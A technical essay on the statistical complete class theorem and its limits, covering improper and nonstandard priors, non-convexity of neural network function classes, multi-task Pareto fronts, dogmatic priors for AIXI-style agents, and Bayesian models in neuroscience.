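Statisticians have tried to restore the link between non-dominated and Bayes policies by widening what counts as Bayes. Wald proposed including every policy that is ε-Bayes for all ε > 0. Suppose the set of policies is compact and the risk is lower semicontinuous, meaning that it cannot jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of policies. Then for any policy, some member of this wider class does at least as well in every state. The class also contains dominated policies, such as the sample mean in ten dimensions.

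Wald also considered limits of Bayes policies, and Lucien Le Cam and Lawrence Brown later extended the results. The sample mean is such a limit, since Kx/(K + 1) approaches x as K grows. In Brown's version, as Duanmu and Roy report it, every non-dominated policy is a limit of Bayes policies whose priors each cover finitely many states. This holds when the actions form a closed convex set in Euclidean space, the loss is strictly convex in the action and grows without bound for extreme actions, and every observation has positive density in every state. But a limit need not be Bayes for any one prior, and some limits are dominated.

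An improper prior spreads an infinite total weight over the states. If we give equal weight to all stretches of the real line of the same length and apply Bayes' rule mechanically, the posterior for θ is a normal distribution centred on x, so the best estimate is x. Sacks observed this in 1963. Stone, and later Berger and Srinivasan, extended Sacks's results to more of the exponential families, which include the normal and binomial distributions. If the loss is suitably continuous and convex, every non-dominated policy in such a model is Bayes for some prior, possibly an improper one. The coin policy that always estimates 0 is an example. With a weight of 1/θ² on each θ, its total weighted risk is 1, while every other policy has infinite total weighted risk.

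A prior with infinite total weight is not a probability distribution. A flat prior on the real line does not give a probability that θ lies between 0 and 1, and the sample mean's risk averaged over it is infinite. With this prior, we can compare estimates only after seeing x. The flat prior also justifies the sample mean in ten dimensions, where the sample mean is dominated.

A finitely additive prior has total probability one, but its probabilities only have to add up over finitely many disjoint events, not infinitely many. It can therefore give every whole number a probability of zero and the set of all whole numbers a probability of one. Heath and Sudderth proved in 1978 that no policy dominates a Bayes policy for such a prior by a positive margin. The converse also holds if the loss is bounded and the class of policies is convex.

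Bounded loss excludes squared error on the real line. Finitely additive priors also have odd consequences for updating. Suppose two people independently pick whole numbers from the uniform prior just described. Whatever the first number is, the second is almost certain to be larger, because only finitely many whole numbers are less than or equal to the first. By the same reasoning, whatever the second number is, the first is almost certain to be larger. So the probability we assign to the second number being larger depends on which number we learn first, and we know this before learning either.

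The most general repair extends the number system. Nonstandard analysis adds infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number, and their reciprocals, which are infinite. The usual rules of arithmetic still apply, so if K is infinite, the sample mean's regret of 1/(K + 1) is infinitesimal. Duanmu and Roy prove that a policy with finite risk has infinitesimal regret under some prior, which may itself use these new numbers, exactly when no mixture of finitely many deterministic policies dominates it by a positive margin. Their theorem doesn't assume compactness or continuity.

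Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) show in *Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* that a policy is non-dominated exactly when there is a prior that gives every state positive, though possibly infinitesimal, weight and under which no ordinary policy has a lower Bayes risk. The positive weight on every state rules out dominance, as full support does in a finite problem.

Their proof starts with a finite number of alternatives to the policy and all mixtures of them. These mixtures form a compact set, so a finite set of states is enough to show that none of them dominates the policy. The finite theorem then gives a prior with full support on those states, and a principle of nonstandard analysis extends the result to all policies and states at once. Because the proof uses mixtures, it still assumes the class of policies is convex.

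This nearly rescues premise 1, but the priors are strange. With an infinite K, every finite interval has an infinitesimal probability, so any mean we could write down is almost impossible under the prior. The proof shows that a suitable prior exists but doesn't construct one. It is hard to see what it would mean for a network to have such beliefs, so the result supports premise 3 less than premise 1.

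### What a finite vocabulary and context window restore

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take as input. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000. A policy assigns a probability distribution over the vocabulary to each input. If we allow every such assignment, including those with zero probabilities, the set of policies is compact.

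Suppose the network samples a token and the loss is bounded and depends only on that token and the state, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Even if there are infinitely many states, each affects the risk only through a finite list of bounded numbers, one for each pair of input and token. Each number is the probability of the input in that state times the loss from the token. Adding the limits of these lists as extra states makes the set of states compact. The risk is continuous because it is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.

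Duanmu and Roy's theorem for compact states then applies, and every non-dominated policy is Bayes for an ordinary prior over the states and their limits. The same is true of an agent whose actions affect what it sees next, as long as it stops after a fixed number of steps, because it then has only finitely many deterministic policies. This requires every mixture of policies to be available, which is a strong assumption for a network of fixed size.

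Duanmu and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a policy to be non-dominated, which applies when the set of policies is compact and the risks are bounded and continuous in the policy. For every state and every ε > 0, some finitely additive prior must give the state a positive weight w and the policy a regret of at most εw. The sample mean in ten dimensions would fail a test of this kind at the origin, because the normal priors under which its regret is small give the neighbourhood of the origin a weight much smaller than that regret.

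Log loss, the usual training loss, grows to infinity as the probability of the actual token approaches zero. Networks avoid infinite losses by ending in a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into strictly positive probabilities. But this makes the set of policies non-compact. If the same token follows a certain input in every state, a softmax can give that token a probability of 0.99 or 0.999 but never 1. Some other setting of the scores therefore always does better, so every policy is dominated, as with the actions above 0.

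If we admit zero probabilities, the policies are compact again, but the risk can be infinite. Komaki (2010), in *Bayesian Predictive Densities Based on Latent Information Priors*, proves a theorem for this case when the data and the outcome being forecast each have finitely many possible values. The risk is the expected log loss in excess of that of the true probabilities. For every forecasting policy, some limit of Bayes forecasts does at least as well in every state. The set of states need not be compact to begin with, because we can add its limit points. The priors also converge, and taking limits matters only for data to which the limiting prior gives zero probability. For all other data, the forecast is that prior's posterior predictive.

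In one of Komaki's examples, a person sees two flips of a coin and uses the raw frequency of heads as the forecast for the third. The forecast is 0 after no heads, 1/2 after one head, and 1 after two. This policy has zero risk if the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, and infinite risk for every other coin. Its forecasts after no heads and after two heads match those of a prior that allows only these two coins. That prior gives one head in two flips zero probability, so it implies no forecast for that case. If we mix in a uniform prior with a weight that shrinks to zero, the missing forecast is 1/2, which matches the policy.

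No policy dominates one that forecasts a probability of heads of 0 after no heads and 1 after two heads, because only those forecasts have zero risk for both the coin that always lands tails and the coin that always lands heads. So with log loss, a policy can be non-dominated even though its expected loss is infinite in almost every state.

The horizon may also be unbounded. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, considers predictors that forecast each symbol of an infinite sequence, drawn from a finite alphabet, using all the symbols before it. The states are the processes that might generate the sequence, and the loss is the long-run average excess log loss per symbol. The set of predictors is compact in a natural sense, but the risk is not lower semicontinuous, so Wald's conditions fail.

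If no predictor has zero long-run loss on every process in the set, every predictor is dominated. When a predictor has positive long-run loss on some process, we can mix it half and half with the true probabilities of that process. The mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the original predictor gives it, so its total log loss is at most one bit higher, and its long-run average loss is no higher. The mixture also gives every sequence at least half its true probability under the chosen process, so its long-run loss on that process is zero. The mixture therefore dominates the original, and we can improve it again in the same way.

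Bayesian mixtures still do nearly as well per symbol as any other predictor over long sequences. Ryabko proves that for any set of processes and any predictor, there is a Bayesian mixture of countably many processes from the set whose total loss after n symbols exceeds the predictor's by at most about 8 log n, whichever process in the set is the true one. For a million coin flips, that is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per flip, plus smaller terms. One of those terms is proportional to the size of the alphabet, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the bound becomes tight only for very long sequences. No constant could replace 8 log n, because for some sets the extra loss of every Bayesian mixture relative to another predictor grows without limit, though perhaps very slowly.

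The guarantee also requires the true process to be in the set. Ryabko constructs a set of predictors, each with its own fixed sequence of zeros and ones in which the proportion of ones is p. As long as the data match its sequence, a predictor gives 1 a probability of p and 0 a probability of 1 − p. After the first mismatch, it gives all the probability to 2 for every later symbol. When the data are one of these sequences and p = 0.11, the best predictor in the set loses about half a bit per symbol, and so does the simple rule of always giving 1 a probability of 0.11. A Bayesian mixture of the set loses at least one bit per symbol on average over such sequences, no better than guessing between 0 and 1 at random, because it must also learn which sequence the data follow. The simple rule is also Bayesian, but its prior puts all the probability on a process outside the set, a coin that lands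 on 1 with probability 0.11.

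## Where neural networks break the theorem's assumptions

A finite vocabulary and context window remove most of the problems that infinite sets cause. But neural networks can still break three assumptions that the theorem makes even in finite problems: that every mixture of available policies is also available, that the world does not respond to the policy, and that the loss ranks all outcomes within each state.

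### When no single network matches a mixture

Suppose a problem has two states and only three policies, with risks of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). No policy dominates another, but the (6, 6) policy isn't optimal under any prior, like action B in Demski's example. Under every prior, one of the other two has a Bayes risk of 5 or less, so the (6, 6) policy has a Bayes regret of at least 1. A coin toss between the other two would have a risk of 5 in each state and so dominate the (6, 6) policy, but it isn't one of the available policies.

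Engineers usually fix a network's size before training, so the available policies are the functions that networks of that size can compute. The average of two such functions may need a larger network. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, can compute either max(0, x) or max(0, −x), depending on its weights. The average of these two functions is |x|/2, which rises on both sides of zero. A network with one ReLU unit is always flat on one side, so the average needs two units.

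Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that the set of functions a fixed architecture can represent is not convex if the architecture has at least one hidden layer and its activation function (the rule that each hidden unit applies to its input) is not a polynomial. The common activation functions are not polynomials. In a convex set, we can average any member with any other, in any proportions, without leaving the set. The paper shows that the functions with this property include no more linearly independent functions than the network has weights. But shifting a network's input gives another network of the same size, and the set contains infinitely many linearly independent functions, so some of its members lack the property.

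For ReLU and several other activation functions, they also show that the distance from an average to the nearest network has no upper limit. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 multiplies the outputs by 100, so we can make any gap as large as we like. Probabilities can't be scaled up this way, so the gap for a language model, whose outputs are probabilities, could be small.

Training is difficult because of a different non-convexity, that of the loss as a function of the weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, explains that the training loss is convex as a function of what the network computes, but the set of functions the network can compute is typically non-convex and can have large holes. *Asymptotic convexity of wide and shallow neural networks* (Borkar, 2025) shows for a simple model that the output approaches a convex function of the weights as the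 network gets wider. If the risk in each state were convex in the weights, averaging the weights of two networks would do at least as well as mixing the networks, and the theorem would apply. Borkar's result doesn't establish this, because it concerns the output rather than the risk and holds only in the limit of infinite width.

### Trade-offs that no weighting selects

A non-convex set of functions could still have a risk set whose lower edge is convex, so we need to look at the risks too. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) examines them for networks that learn several tasks at once. The usual training method minimizes a weighted sum of the task losses. If we treat the tasks as states and the weights as a prior, this sum is the Bayes risk. The non-dominated networks make up the trade-off frontier, or Pareto front.

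The networks in the paper are linear, with one hidden layer shared by all tasks and a separate output layer for each task, and the loss is squared error. If there are at least as many hidden units as tasks, one network can do as well as possible on every task, and minimizing the weighted sum of the task losses selects it for any positive weights. With fewer hidden units, doing better on one task can mean doing worse on another.

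Suppose there are three tasks and one hidden unit. Scale the ideal linear predictions for the tasks to length one, let each pair have a correlation of −0.2, and leave out the error that no linear network can avoid. A network can then have a loss of 0.2 on any one task and 0.8 on each of the others, or it can be balanced, with a loss of 0.64 on each task. No other network with one hidden unit dominates the balanced one. But for any weights that add up to one, some network has a weighted loss of at most 0.6, so no weights select the balanced network, just as none select the policy at (6, 6).

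Hu and colleagues trace this to the signs of correlations. The share of a task that the hidden unit captures depends on the square of its correlation with the task's ideal predictions, so positive and negative correlations count equally. Each pattern of signs gives its own surface of achievable losses, and a balanced network's losses can lie in the crease where surfaces meet. With one hidden unit, weighted sums reach the whole frontier if we can flip the signs of some ideal predictions so that no pair has a negative correlation. Under some assumptions about the frontier's shape, this condition is also necessary. In the example above, flipping any one of the three still leaves a negative pair. For randomly drawn tasks, the chance of meeting the condition shrinks rapidly as the number of tasks grows.

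In another test of the theory, 100,000 networks with one hidden unit each were trained on robot arm data to predict three torques, with the three tasks weighted at random. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the frontier, where a network does well on only one or two tasks. Two algorithms designed for multiple objectives found balanced networks in the middle of the frontier.

The proofs cover only linear networks with either one hidden unit or one fewer than the number of tasks, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether the proofs extend to non-linear networks. The evidence from larger networks is mixed. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which weighted sums did as well as specialized methods or better. But weighted sums can find good networks and still miss part of the frontier, so good performance doesn't show that they reach all of it. In a test on reducing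 bias, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) found similar frontiers with weighted sums and with a method that does not need convexity. Most of the frontiers in *Common pitfalls to avoid while using multiobjective optimization in machine learning* (2024) were convex, and the paper warns that a convex frontier can look non-convex on logarithmic axes. *PINNverse* (2025), which trains networks to satisfy differential equations, describes frontiers with both convex and concave regions as typical.

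*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which weighted sums reach every point on the frontier. One example is a decision problem with finitely many situations and actions and a penalty for departing from a reference policy, as in some methods for fine-tuning language models. The problem is not convex in the policy's probabilities, but it becomes convex if we describe each policy by how often each combination of situation and action occurs. This works because the policy may use any probabilities in any situation, so the guarantee does not extend to a network too small to represent all those policies.

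Training with a different objective can reach the missing points. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted loss instead of the sum, also finds solutions on the non-convex parts of a frontier. With equal weights, it would pick (6, 6) from the three policies above, since the other two each have a largest loss of 10.

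### Randomizing, averaging and adding capacity

Hu and colleagues suggest choosing at random which of several networks to use. The expected loss is then a weighted average of the networks' losses, which makes the frontier convex. In the three-task example, a random choice among the three lopsided networks has an expected loss of 0.6 on each task and so dominates the balanced network. But this policy requires storing three networks, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that randomization adds representational power.

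Sampling tokens at random does not let a language model reproduce every mixture of networks. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two networks outputs a single token. To match this, one model must give each token the average of the two networks' probabilities on every input, which may require a larger network.

If the loss is convex, randomizing isn't necessary, because averaging the outputs is never worse. Suppose one network forecasts a 20% chance of heads and another forecasts 60%. With squared error, choosing between them at random has an expected loss of 0.40 if the coin lands heads and 0.20 if it lands tails. Forecasting the average, 40%, lowers these losses to 0.36 and 0.16. Log loss is also convex and gives the same ordering. The general result is Jensen's inequality, which Duanmu and Roy use for convex losses. For forecasts of normally distributed data under a version of log loss,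 *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) proves that no admissible policy randomizes.

This reply works only if the average is available. Here are the options in the three-task example:

| Policy | Expected loss on each task | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced network | 0.64 | 1 |
| Random choice among the three lopsided networks | 0.60 | 1 in each of three networks |
| Average of the three lopsided networks' outputs | 0.40 | 2 |
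| Best balanced network with two hidden units | 0.20 | 2 |

Averaging beats randomizing, but it needs a second hidden unit, and a network with two hidden units can do better than the average. With two units, this example also meets Hu and colleagues' condition for weighted sums to reach the whole frontier. Convex loss also doesn't help when a system must give an answer that is either right or wrong, since there may be no intermediate answer to choose.

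More capacity narrows the gap. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) shows that a single network with Kp weights can compute the average of K networks with p weights each, by placing the smaller networks side by side and averaging their outputs in the last layer. The paper therefore calls the space of networks "almost convex".

When the loss is convex, an approximate version of the complete class theorem holds for neural networks. In a problem with k states, the mixture that improves most on a given network needs at most k other networks. Averaging their outputs does at least as well as choosing among them at random, and a single network about k times as large can compute that average. So if no network of that larger size dominates the given network by more than ε, no mixture of networks of the original size does either. By the minimax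 argument for finite problems, the given network's expected loss under some prior is then within ε of the lowest that any network of its size can achieve.

The condition is hard to satisfy, because it compares a network with others k times as large, and the number of possible states behind a text is enormous. The conclusion is also weaker than the original theorem's, because the best network of a given size may be far from the best policy of any kind.

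Gidel and colleagues prove a minimax theorem for certain games between two neural networks. Each player has a network with p weights that loses at most about ε to opponents with up to about ε√p weights, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For a network with a billion weights and ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers only opponents with up to roughly 3,000 weights, so it is weak even for large networks.

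### When the world responds to the policy

The theorem allows an agent's actions to change what it observes later, but it assumes that the state itself doesn't depend on the policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) discusses the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an AI agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

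If we treat the copy's choice as the state, defecting dominates cooperating, because it yields 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. But the copy makes the same choice as the agent, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. Removing the "dominated" policy would therefore leave the worse one.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose an outbreak is certain unless a health authority prevents it, which the authority will do if a forecaster puts its probability at 50% or more. Under squared error, a forecast f below 1/2 has a loss of (1 − f)², which is above 1/4. A forecast of 1/2 or more has a loss of f², which is lowest at f = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The best forecast is therefore 50%, even though the outbreak then has no chance of happening. If the forecaster reported zero instead, the authority would not act and the outbreak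 would happen.

Scott Garrabrant concludes from such cases that dominance arguments for Bayesian probability presuppose that the world does not depend on what the agent believes. In his view, they therefore give no reason to assign probabilities to facts the agent controls. He accepts Bayesian reasoning about facts the agent cannot influence, and many future observations also depend on such facts. Demski is not sure that Garrabrant's argument works, but he takes the open question to be whether the complete class theorem makes sense when sentences can refer to the agent's own beliefs.

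One could reply by including the world's response in the description of the state. Each state then specifies how the world would react to every policy, so the state no longer depends on which policy the agent has. In the twin case, the state is "the copy does whatever the agent does", and cooperating dominates defecting. If we may also pick a policy by a coin toss before the world reacts, the hyperplane proof works again and supplies a prior. Mixtures are less useful if others can detect them. For example, if any policy that randomized incurred a loss of 10, (6, 6) would again be non-dominated without being Bayes.

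Even where this reply succeeds, only part of the theorem still holds. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor examines an agent's policy, and someone tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $1. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10, but only if the agent would have paid after tails.

A policy of paying gains $10 if the coin lands heads and loses $1 if it lands tails, while refusing gains and loses nothing. Neither policy dominates the other, and paying is the Bayes policy for any prior that gives heads a probability above 1/11. But after seeing tails, an agent that updates and then picks the best action will refuse, because paying can no longer gain it anything. The proof that updating leads to the Bayes policy assumed that the action for each observation could be chosen separately, but here the action after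 tails affects the payoff after heads. A policy can therefore be Bayes for some prior and still choose differently from an agent that updates.

Meulemans and colleagues keep Bayesian updating but change what the agent is uncertain about. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agents themselves, so they also predict their own actions. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do, which makes it reasonable to cooperate with a copy. If the prior gives some weight to the true universe (the "grain of truth" condition), the agents' predictions converge to the truth. Their behaviour then approaches an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices.

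The grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet because the agent's prior has to include other agents that are predicting the agent. Meulemans and colleagues meet it for a very broad class of universes by using reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. This shows that a Bayesian agent can reason consistently about a world that contains it. But the theory assumes that the agents are Bayesian, so it does not prove that every non-dominated policy in such a world is Bayesian.

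The theorem assumes that the state of the world does not depend on the policy. This holds when a language model learns to predict existing text, because its forecast cannot change the next token. It can fail once people act on the model's output, or when the model deals with other agents that can predict it or are copies of it.

### When preferences within a state are incomplete

The theorem also takes a numerical loss as given, so within each state any two outcomes are comparable and the ranking is transitive. In 2023 Thornley objected that this assumes much of what coherence arguments are supposed to establish. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. An agent that was indifferent between the two would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Thornley calls the first agent's lack of preference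 a preferential gap, which makes its preferences incomplete.

Such an agent could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar worse off. Thornley replies that it can avoid this by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, following this rule never requires it to act against its preferences. The agent therefore doesn't have to complete its preferences to avoid sure losses.

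Demski's post tries to avoid assuming a numerical loss. Demski begins with a ranking of policies within each world and derives the numbers using the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which preferences over lotteries that satisfy four axioms can be represented by expected utility. The commenter jessicata pointed out that preferences over lotteries already involve probabilities. Demski answered that the post removes the assumptions one at a time. Demski also sketches how to do without two of the axioms, independence and continuity, but keeps completeness, so this derivation does not answer Thornley.

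Another reply uses several losses instead of one. Suppose an agent cares about speed and accuracy and has no fixed rate of exchange between them. It handles a single request, which is equally likely to be of either of two types. On one type it can gain 3 units of speed by losing 1 unit of accuracy, and on the other it can gain 3 units of accuracy by losing 1 unit of speed. It doesn't prefer either trade to its default, so it declines whichever one it is offered. Always accepting would gain it an average of 1 unit of each. Thornley's rule does not prevent this missed gain, because the agent has turned nothing down before the request arrives.

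If we count each state-criterion pair as a separate coordinate, the hyperplane proof still applies. It gives weights under which a non-dominated policy minimizes the weighted total, provided mixtures are available. Demski similarly reinterprets the states as people whose preferences a group must reconcile. In the example, accepting both trades is optimal for any weight on speed between 25% and 75%. Pressure to avoid dominated policies would therefore make the agent act as if it had some rate of exchange between the criteria, but would not determine the rate. It also would not give the agent complete preferences, since an agent with incomplete preferences can adopt a non-dominated plan and keep to it.

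For a trained network, the simplest reply to Thornley's objection is that the training loss supplies the ordering. Log loss assigns a number to every pair of forecast and outcome, whether or not the network has anything like preferences. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) points out that a dominated policy fails by the standard the analyst chose, not by an external one. So the objection does not affect the theorem's use for predictors, but the theorem's conclusion covers only performance on that loss. A language model could forecast text exactly as some prior requires and still have preferential gaps between outcomes it can bring about when it acts as an agent.

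Even for prediction, meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting another. Polson and Zantedeschi compare admissibility with three other standards, including whether a system's prediction intervals contain the true value as often as they should. For each ordered pair of standards, they construct a system that meets the first but fails the second.

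## How little it means to be Bayes for some prior

Even if premise 1 holds without exception, we learn something about a policy from it only if there are other policies that no prior justifies. Guessing against the flip in the two-coin example is one such policy. But a prior that is certain of one state justifies ignoring all evidence. As with the two-headed coin, it also allows a policy to do anything after observations that the prior rules out.

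The theorem may not exclude any forecasting rule. Suppose a rule gives a probability for the next coin flip after every sequence of flips. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to each flip in a sequence gives a probability for the whole sequence, so the rule describes a random process. If that process is one of the states, a prior that puts all its weight on it yields the rule's forecasts. So if any process can be a state, every forecasting rule is Bayes for some prior, however badly it forecasts real coins.

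### When no policy is dominated

Suppose someone guesses three flips one at a time, sees each result before the next guess, and loses 1 for each mistake. The states are the eight possible sequences, and the prior gives them equal probability. Whatever has happened so far, the next flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, so every policy has an expected loss of 1.5, whether it repeats the last result or guesses the opposite. Every policy is therefore Bayes for a prior with full support, so none is dominated.

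*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a similar result for agents that act. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its expected average reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. The states are, roughly, all the environments that a computer program could simulate. In this setting, the paper shows, no policy dominates any other.

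The proof is by contradiction. If policy B dominated policy A, B would do better than A in some environment, so the two would act differently after some history that both can reach. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for A that reproduces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes A's next action and no reward forever if it takes any other. A does better than B there, so B does not dominate A. A program for this environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it exists even if no program can compute A. The environment also needs only finitely many internal states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments.

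This is also a problem for premise 2. If no policy is dominated, an optimizer that only replaces dominated policies never changes its policy. To favor one policy over another, an optimizer has to give some environments more weight than others.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter also show that for almost any policy, there is a prior that makes a Bayesian agent follow it. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. Its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

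For any such prior and any computable policy π, we can add a hypothesis under which the world behaves as the original prior predicts while the agent follows π, but reward is zero forever once the agent departs from π. If we give this hypothesis 100 times the weight of the original prior, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from π will end its rewards forever.

While the agent follows π, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so no observation can shift its belief between them. If it departs from π, it can expect a value of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. It will therefore follow π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The prior still has full support, so it would count as non-dogmatic under Demski's post, which defines "non-dogmatic" as ruling out no state.

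Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. An agent dogmatic about π will do worse than random guessing, which gets half the bits right. For any chosen margin, there is a full-support prior under which even "do nothing" comes within that margin of the best achievable value. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal, on all the histories it can reach, under some full-support prior. There is also a single full-support prior under which all policies are equally good, because it scrambles the agent's actions with random bits so that rewards do not depend on what the agent chose.

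These results depend on the agent valuing future rewards. If it values only the next reward, the threat of losing later ones has no effect, and AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences. Leike and Hutter mention another exception. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, and it looks further and further ahead over time, the Bayes policy's value approaches the best possible.

### Agents that stop exploring

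With an infinite lifetime, full support does exclude some policies. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets this standard, but *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) proved that it does not and extended the result to other fixed priors. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that the agent eventually stops exploring. *AIXIjs* (2017) attributes this to the agent's own estimate that more exploration is not worthwhile.

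In one of Lattimore and Hutter's constructions, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2. The action "down" gives no reward at first, but after a long enough run of it, every later "down" gives a reward of 1. An agent that has given up on long runs of "down" will never discover this.

Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that does better in the long run. It has a list of environments and usually acts as if the first one that fits its observations so far were the true one, but it also explores at random, in bursts that become longer and rarer. With the usual geometric discounting, in which each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, this policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment. Orseau's theorem implies that it is not Bayes for any prior that gives all these environments some weight, and Leike and Hutter's argument shows that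 it is non-dominated.

Even this policy is Bayes if the prior need not have full support. A prior that assigns probability 1 to actions never affecting rewards makes every policy optimal. Over a finite lifetime, this policy can also be Bayes for a full-support prior.

Orseau's theorem is consistent with the result on dogmatic priors. That result covers only computable policies, and no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, because for any such policy there is an environment that computes the policy's next action and rewards only the other actions.

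It is also unclear whether an agent should aim for weak asymptotic optimality. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap, since nothing better is available once the agent is there. An agent that explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal also has to take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. So a Bayesian agent that stops exploring is not necessarily making a mistake. But a commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that unless we know a Bayesian agent's prior, we can say little about how much it will explore or learn.

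### Priors found afterwards

A prior can justify a policy without having produced it. This was the point of jessicata's analogy to Nash bargaining, which picks the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing $100, get nothing if they disagree, and care only about their own money. Nash bargaining gives them $50 each. If someone offers to double whatever Bob receives, Nash bargaining still divides the $100 equally, so Ann gets $50 and Bob ends up with $100.

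An observer can describe both deals as maximizing a weighted total. Equal weights fit the first deal, but they fit every other division of the $100 just as well. The second deal fits only if Ann's dollars count twice as much as Bob's. Someone actually maximizing the equally weighted total would have given Bob the whole $100 once the doubling was on offer. So an observer can find weights that fit each deal after the fact, but can't use the first deal's weights to predict the second.

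The same can happen with priors. Suppose a statistician must estimate a coin's chance of heads θ after n flips, with squared error as the loss. The statistician has no prior and picks the policy with the lowest worst-case risk. After h heads, this policy's estimate is

(h + √n/2) / (n + √n).

After h heads in 4 flips, the statistician's estimate is (h + 1)/6, which is the Bayes estimate under a uniform prior. After h heads in 100 flips, it is (h + 5)/110, which is the Bayes estimate for someone who starts out as though they had already seen five heads and five tails. No single prior gives both estimates. If all 100 flips land heads, the statistician's estimate is about 95%, while the uniform prior would give 99%.

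If a prior actually generates a policy, we can use it to predict what the policy will do in a new problem. A prior chosen only because it fits the policy in one problem may not fit it in the next.

### The theorem in brain science

Some neuroscientists use the complete class theorem to argue that we can describe brains as Bayesian. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, cite it for the claim that any admissible behaviour is optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function. They add that other pairs may fit the same behaviour. *Observing the Observer (I)* likewise concludes that the problem of inferring people's beliefs and goals from their behaviour always has a solution, but not a unique one.

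The two coins show why. The prior and the losses affect the best guess only through the ratio of two products, one for each coin: its prior probability times the loss from misidentifying it. Someone who always names the 80% coin might consider it five times as likely as the other and both mistakes equally bad. Or they might consider the coins equally likely and think it five times as bad to misidentify the 80% coin. They would make the same guesses in both cases, so we can't infer their prior from their guesses alone.

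Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, apply the theorem to neural networks. They infer that we can view any network that minimizes a cost function as performing approximate Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs. They acknowledge that the theorem does not specify the form of the network's model of the world, so they work out a specific model for one class of simplified brain-like networks. That model is more informative than the general claim because it assigns a meaning to each of the network's variables.

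Other writers leave out the condition that the behaviour be admissible. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* takes the theorem to suggest that any behaviour, even pathological behaviour, is optimal under some prior belief, and proposes looking for that belief in therapy. According to *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), there are suitable priors for any pair of behaviours and preferences. This is false if we hold the preferences fixed, since no prior makes it optimal to guess against the flip when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct guess. If we may choose the preferences too, the claim is true but trivial, because a loss of 0 for whatever the person does and 1 for everything else makes any behaviour optimal under every prior.

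*Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* discusses this freedom as "the embarrassment of Bayesian riches". We can explain any behaviour as optimal inference by choosing a suitable prior and utility function, but drug-induced psychosis and dementia probably involve inference that has broken down. If we may choose both the prior and the utility function after seeing the behaviour, we cannot tell broken inference from sound inference that starts from strange beliefs.

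Critics have made this charge against Bayesian theories of the mind in general. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods (the probabilities of the observations given each state) and utilities in so many ways that the models are unfalsifiable. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that this misdescribes how researchers use the models, and that the critics did not compare the framework with specific alternatives. In their answer, Bowers and Davis (2012) discuss a model that explains motion illusions as optimal perception, and say they think it quite likely that other priors and likelihoods would fit the data just as well.

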